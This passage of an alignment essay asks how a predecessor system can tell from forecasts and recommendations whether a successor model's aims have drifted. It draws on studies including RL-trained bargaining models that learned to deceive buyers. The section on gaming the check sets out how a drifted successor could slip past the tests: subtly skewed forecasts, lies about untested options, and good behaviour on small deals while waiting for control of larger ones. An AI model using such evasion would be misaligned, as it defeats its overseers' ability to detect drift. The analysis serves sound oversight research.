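The payment is a proper score, where higher is better, minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The expert still receives that benefit, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves only the proper score, which rewards honesty. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. If the expert already wants what the decision maker wants, the decision maker doesn't need to pay to prevent harmful misreports. If their interests conflict, the payment needed to get the expert to take part can be as large as the biggest difference that any decision makes to the expert.

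The decision maker, however, has to know how much the expert values each decision. A mayor might find out about a kickback, but the predecessor doesn't know what the successor wants. If it knows each of the successor's values only to within a margin δ, the successor may be able to gain up to 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the predecessor always uses the lower end of its range, for example. Even then, with a Brier score and a margin of 0.01, a forecast could be off by 0.1, more than enough to turn 0.7 into 0.76. Larger rewards would discourage this, especially if the penalties were steepest near our side's thresholds. But the predecessor has to offer something the successor wants, and a successor that cares only about how negotiations turn out may want nothing except influence over them.

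Concealing the threshold would also help, though Boutilier notes that an expert who can roughly guess it still has a reason to misreport. His model assumes that everyone sees the weather regardless of where the mayor holds the ceremony, but our side sees the counterpart's reply only to the demand we make.

A good test record doesn't rule out the successor misreporting its forecasts later. If its forecasts can't affect any demands during the test, and a good score gets it the job, honest forecasting is the best strategy even for a drifted successor. It gains a reason to misreport when the predecessor starts relying on it.

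### Training that changes both

In the table, the chance of kept aims stayed at 50% because better judgment and drift were independent before the test, but in practice they may be related. Suppose 60% of successors with better judgment have drifted, compared with 40% of the rest, because the training that improves judgment also tends to alter aims. The chance of kept aims is still 50% before the test, but it falls to 44% after a pass. If the two drift rates were swapped, it would rise to 56%.

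Some recent evidence shows that training meant to improve a model's conduct can make it worse at predicting people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions that developers had tuned to give answers people approve of. They tested 120 such pairs on 10,050 decisions people had made in games.

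In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round. In the negotiation game, they haggled over a price. The people weren't told they were playing against language models. At each decision, the researchers gave each predicting model the rules and the conversation so far, then measured the probabilities it assigned to the words for accepting and refusing. They compared these models in pairs and counted a win for the one whose probabilities correlated better with what people did, leaving out pairs in which neither predicted well.

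| Decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across all four families of repeated games, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. They still won about five times as often when both models in a pair saw the same text, so differences in prompts don't explain the result. Shapira and colleagues propose that alignment leads models to predict behaviour that people endorse. This works well for a single decision, which tends to follow textbook advice, but less well after a few rounds, when people retaliate, bluff and respond to how the other side has treated them.

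The 235 comparisons are not fully independent, because 97 of them involve models from the Qwen family and all the models in a game predicted the same human decisions. But the advantage was consistent across model families. More importantly, correlation does not measure calibration, so a model can have the higher correlation and still have a worse Brier score. The comparisons also exclude leading commercial models, because their base versions aren't public.

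If these results carry over to Brier scores, a predecessor that chose the better forecaster of repeated bargaining would usually choose the base model, which lacks the training meant to make it behave acceptably. This is a reason to doubt that better forecasts and acceptable aims go together. It doesn't show that the base model has worse aims, and the base model may not have stable aims at all.

Training a model to bargain for profit can also change its conduct. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to buy or sell cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was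 the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take.

The table compares trained models with the untrained model in about 320 matched negotiations and covers both training methods tested (GRPO and CISPO). The other side was an untrained copy of the model, and only the trained side knew the other's price limit. Another language model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and rated how honest the trained side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness.

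| Trained side | Method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in the trained side's profit | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

In all four cases, the trained side made more money and became less honest, although nobody had rewarded deception. The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so its buyers typically lost money. From results like these, Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that profit-maximising bargaining and deception are "positively correlated".

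The researchers don't report a correlation coefficient, and the link looks looser than that phrase suggests. The least honest of the four trained models also gained the least, probably because its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower. When the researchers removed one step from the CISPO buyer's training, the loss of honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, but the gain in profit fell only from 0.37 to 0.33. Much of the dishonesty therefore wasn't needed for the profit.

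A comparison of five existing models doesn't settle the question either. Their average profits were almost identical, while their honesty scores ranged from 1.11 to 1.36. But each model bargained with a copy of itself, and its profit was an average over both roles, so any model that nearly always reached a deal would get about half the surplus, however honest it was.

The honesty ratings may also partly reflect hard bargaining. In one negotiation over salt, a trained seller opened with a bland remark about finding a fair price and asked for $7.00, though the buyer's limit was $6.17. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty.

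Even so, the experiment shows that better results can come with a change that a predecessor might reject. If the predecessor wanted profit without deceit, the trained model would be a better successor because it earned more, but a worse one because it misled buyers. Forecasts of which prices the other side would accept wouldn't reveal the change for the worse. However, the researchers didn't measure such forecasts. A model that misleads buyers may also have learned a profitable habit without acquiring a new aim.

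### Do mistaken forecasts reveal aims?

One objection is that even accurate forecasters make some mistakes, and these may reveal what they want. People tend to overestimate the chance of outcomes they want, so a successor that consistently expects more negotiations to break down than actually do may want them to break down.

The predecessor could look for this, but the usual measures of calibration would not detect it because they ignore the direction of errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) points out that a model with a given calibration error could be consistently optimistic, consistently pessimistic or neither. It measures direction by comparing the probabilities a model gives to positive and negative outcomes, which should be consistent with each other. Alignment training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models but made all four Llama models more optimistic.

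That makes directional errors hard to interpret. Developers of both families presumably wanted helpful assistants, yet their training moved the bias differently, so the bias may depend more on the details of training than on a model's goals. The aligned models in the study by Shapira and colleagues could likewise seem to hope for cooperative behaviour when they had only learned to expect it.

A successor that wants negotiations to break down can misstate the chance that the counterpart accepts 60 in either direction. It will understate the chance if it believes what it hopes, and deliberately overstate it if it is trying to get our side to demand 60. If both tendencies are present, the errors may cancel out.

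The method is also least informative about the successors the predecessor would most like to use, because better forecasters make fewer mistakes to examine. Even a consistent error of five percentage points takes hundreds of outcomes to detect reliably. Such an error would be a good reason to ask more questions, but failing to find one wouldn't be good evidence that the successor has kept the predecessor's aims.

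### Asking for a recommendation as well

The predecessor can learn more about the successor's aims from its forecasts and choices together than from its forecasts alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. It then used those estimates and decisions to infer how much each model valued different amounts of profit and how averse it was to risk.

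The predecessor could do something similar by stating its aims and asking the successor for both forecasts and a recommendation. If the predecessor says that only our side's average payoff matters, and the successor forecasts 0.9 for 50 and 0.7 for 60, the successor should recommend 50. If it recommends 60, it may be following different aims, it may be bad at acting on its forecasts (a common failing in the experiments described earlier), or it may know something that its forecasts leave out.

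*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probability leaves out relevant information the model has. If it leaves nothing out, adding the model's decision to the probability shouldn't improve predictions of the outcome. Four models gave probabilities and made decisions in four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the probabilities did not. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

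In bargaining, the predecessor could collect cases in which the successor gave a demand of 60 a 0.7 chance of being accepted, and check whether the counterpart accepted more often when the successor also recommended that demand. If so, the recommendations contain useful information that the forecasts don't, and a disagreement between a recommendation and a forecast isn't necessarily a sign of drift. For this check, our side would have to demand 60 whether or not the successor recommended it.

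Yamin and colleagues deliberately use a test that assumes nothing about what the model wants. They also check that as a stated probability rises, the model moves towards actions that are better if the event happens. A model that passes both tests behaves like some rational agent with those beliefs, but that agent could have almost any aims. The successor that values breakdowns at 20 would pass easily. So the predecessor has to state its own aims for a check like this to provide evidence about drift.

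Capable models can follow aims they are given. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for probabilities and decisions about medical tests, a party game with a hidden villain, and the results of social science experiments, with 500 cases of each. They described the same payoffs in three ways. A model might be told that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, changed its decision at close to the right probability under all three descriptions. Weaker models were less accurate and often needed a higher probability before taking a bet.

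If a successor this capable recommends demanding 60 when, by its own forecasts, 50 would better serve the predecessor's aims, a simple mistake is a less likely explanation. But a correct recommendation is weak evidence that the successor has kept those aims, because it can work out what would serve them without sharing them. A successor whose aims have changed can pass by truthfully answering that a system that doesn't value breakdowns should demand 50, then demand 60 once it is in charge.

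### Ways to game the check

A successor that wants our side to demand 60 immediately can also adjust its forecasts to support that recommendation. It could raise its forecast of the probability that the counterpart accepts a demand of 60, from 0.70 to 0.76. Our side would then demand 60 and might eventually notice that the counterpart accepts less often than forecast, but it would need about 457 independent demands to have an 80% chance of telling 0.70 from 0.76.

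The successor could more safely lie about the demand our side won't make, because no reply will test that prediction. It could honestly report a 0.7 probability that the counterpart would accept a demand for 60, but claim that the probability for 50 is only 0.83. Demanding 50 would then seem to be worth 41.5, compared with 42 for demanding 60, so 60 would look like the right recommendation. The successor's record on demands for 60 would still be perfectly calibrated.

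Occasional random demands for 50 would expose this lie if negotiations are frequent. If the true probability is 0.9, about 144 such demands would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Another defence is to ask for the forecasts and the recommendation in separate sessions, as Yamin and colleagues did, so that the successor can't adjust one after seeing the other. But the successor can still work out in each session what the check is for, and two sessions of the same model may well settle on the same false number.

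The predecessor could also vary the aims it states. Beliefs about the counterpart shouldn't depend on what anyone wants, so the successor's forecasts should stay the same. If the predecessor says in one session that a guaranteed 50 is available, the threshold probability for demanding 60 rises from 0.75 to about 0.83. A successor that forecasts 0.76 under the first threshold and 0.84 under the second is probably trying to get our side to demand 60. Yamin and colleagues tried a simpler version, telling models in some prompts that they would be judged by squared error. Forecasts from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed more. A successor that understood the purpose of the test could pass by reporting the same false 0.76 every time.

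The predecessor can also watch how the successor handles small deals, where its choices have consequences and nobody is asking about hypothetical aims. If the successor demands 60 when its earlier forecasts favour 50, that is stronger evidence of drift than if it only recommends demanding 60. But a successor that hopes to control larger deals later has a reason to demand 50 for now.

### Changes that the predecessor might welcome

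A successor that disagrees with the predecessor's stated aims may have good reasons. Suppose it demands 60 because it expects each breakdown to teach other counterparts to offer more, which would earn our side an extra 20 later. A successor that simply likes breakdowns would make the same demand, but this one still has the predecessor's aims and has noticed a consequence that the predecessor missed.

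The predecessor can partly check this explanation against the successor's other forecasts. If the explanation is right, our side should earn more from later counterparts who have heard about a breakdown than from those who haven't. If the successor's forecasts imply a later gain of less than 15 per breakdown, the explanation doesn't justify demanding 60.

Other changes are in what the successor thinks is worth wanting. Suppose the counterpart would accept 50 with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.8. Demanding 60 serves the predecessor's aims better, with an expected value of 48 against 45 for demanding 50. After thinking about fairness, the successor comes to value each unit the counterpart gets at half a unit for our side. It now values an agreement at 50 at 50 + 25 = 75, and an agreement at 60 at 60 + 20 = 80. The expected values become 67.5 for demanding 50 and 64 for demanding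 60, so it recommends 50. The check flags this change just as it would flag a liking for breakdowns.

Whether this is drift depends on whether the predecessor would endorse the change on reflection, and the predecessor can't learn that from forecasts about counterparts. It has to hear the successor's reasons and think about them. But a successor that is good at predicting how others will respond may also be good at predicting which arguments will persuade the predecessor. The better it is at this, the less the predecessor can infer from being persuaded.
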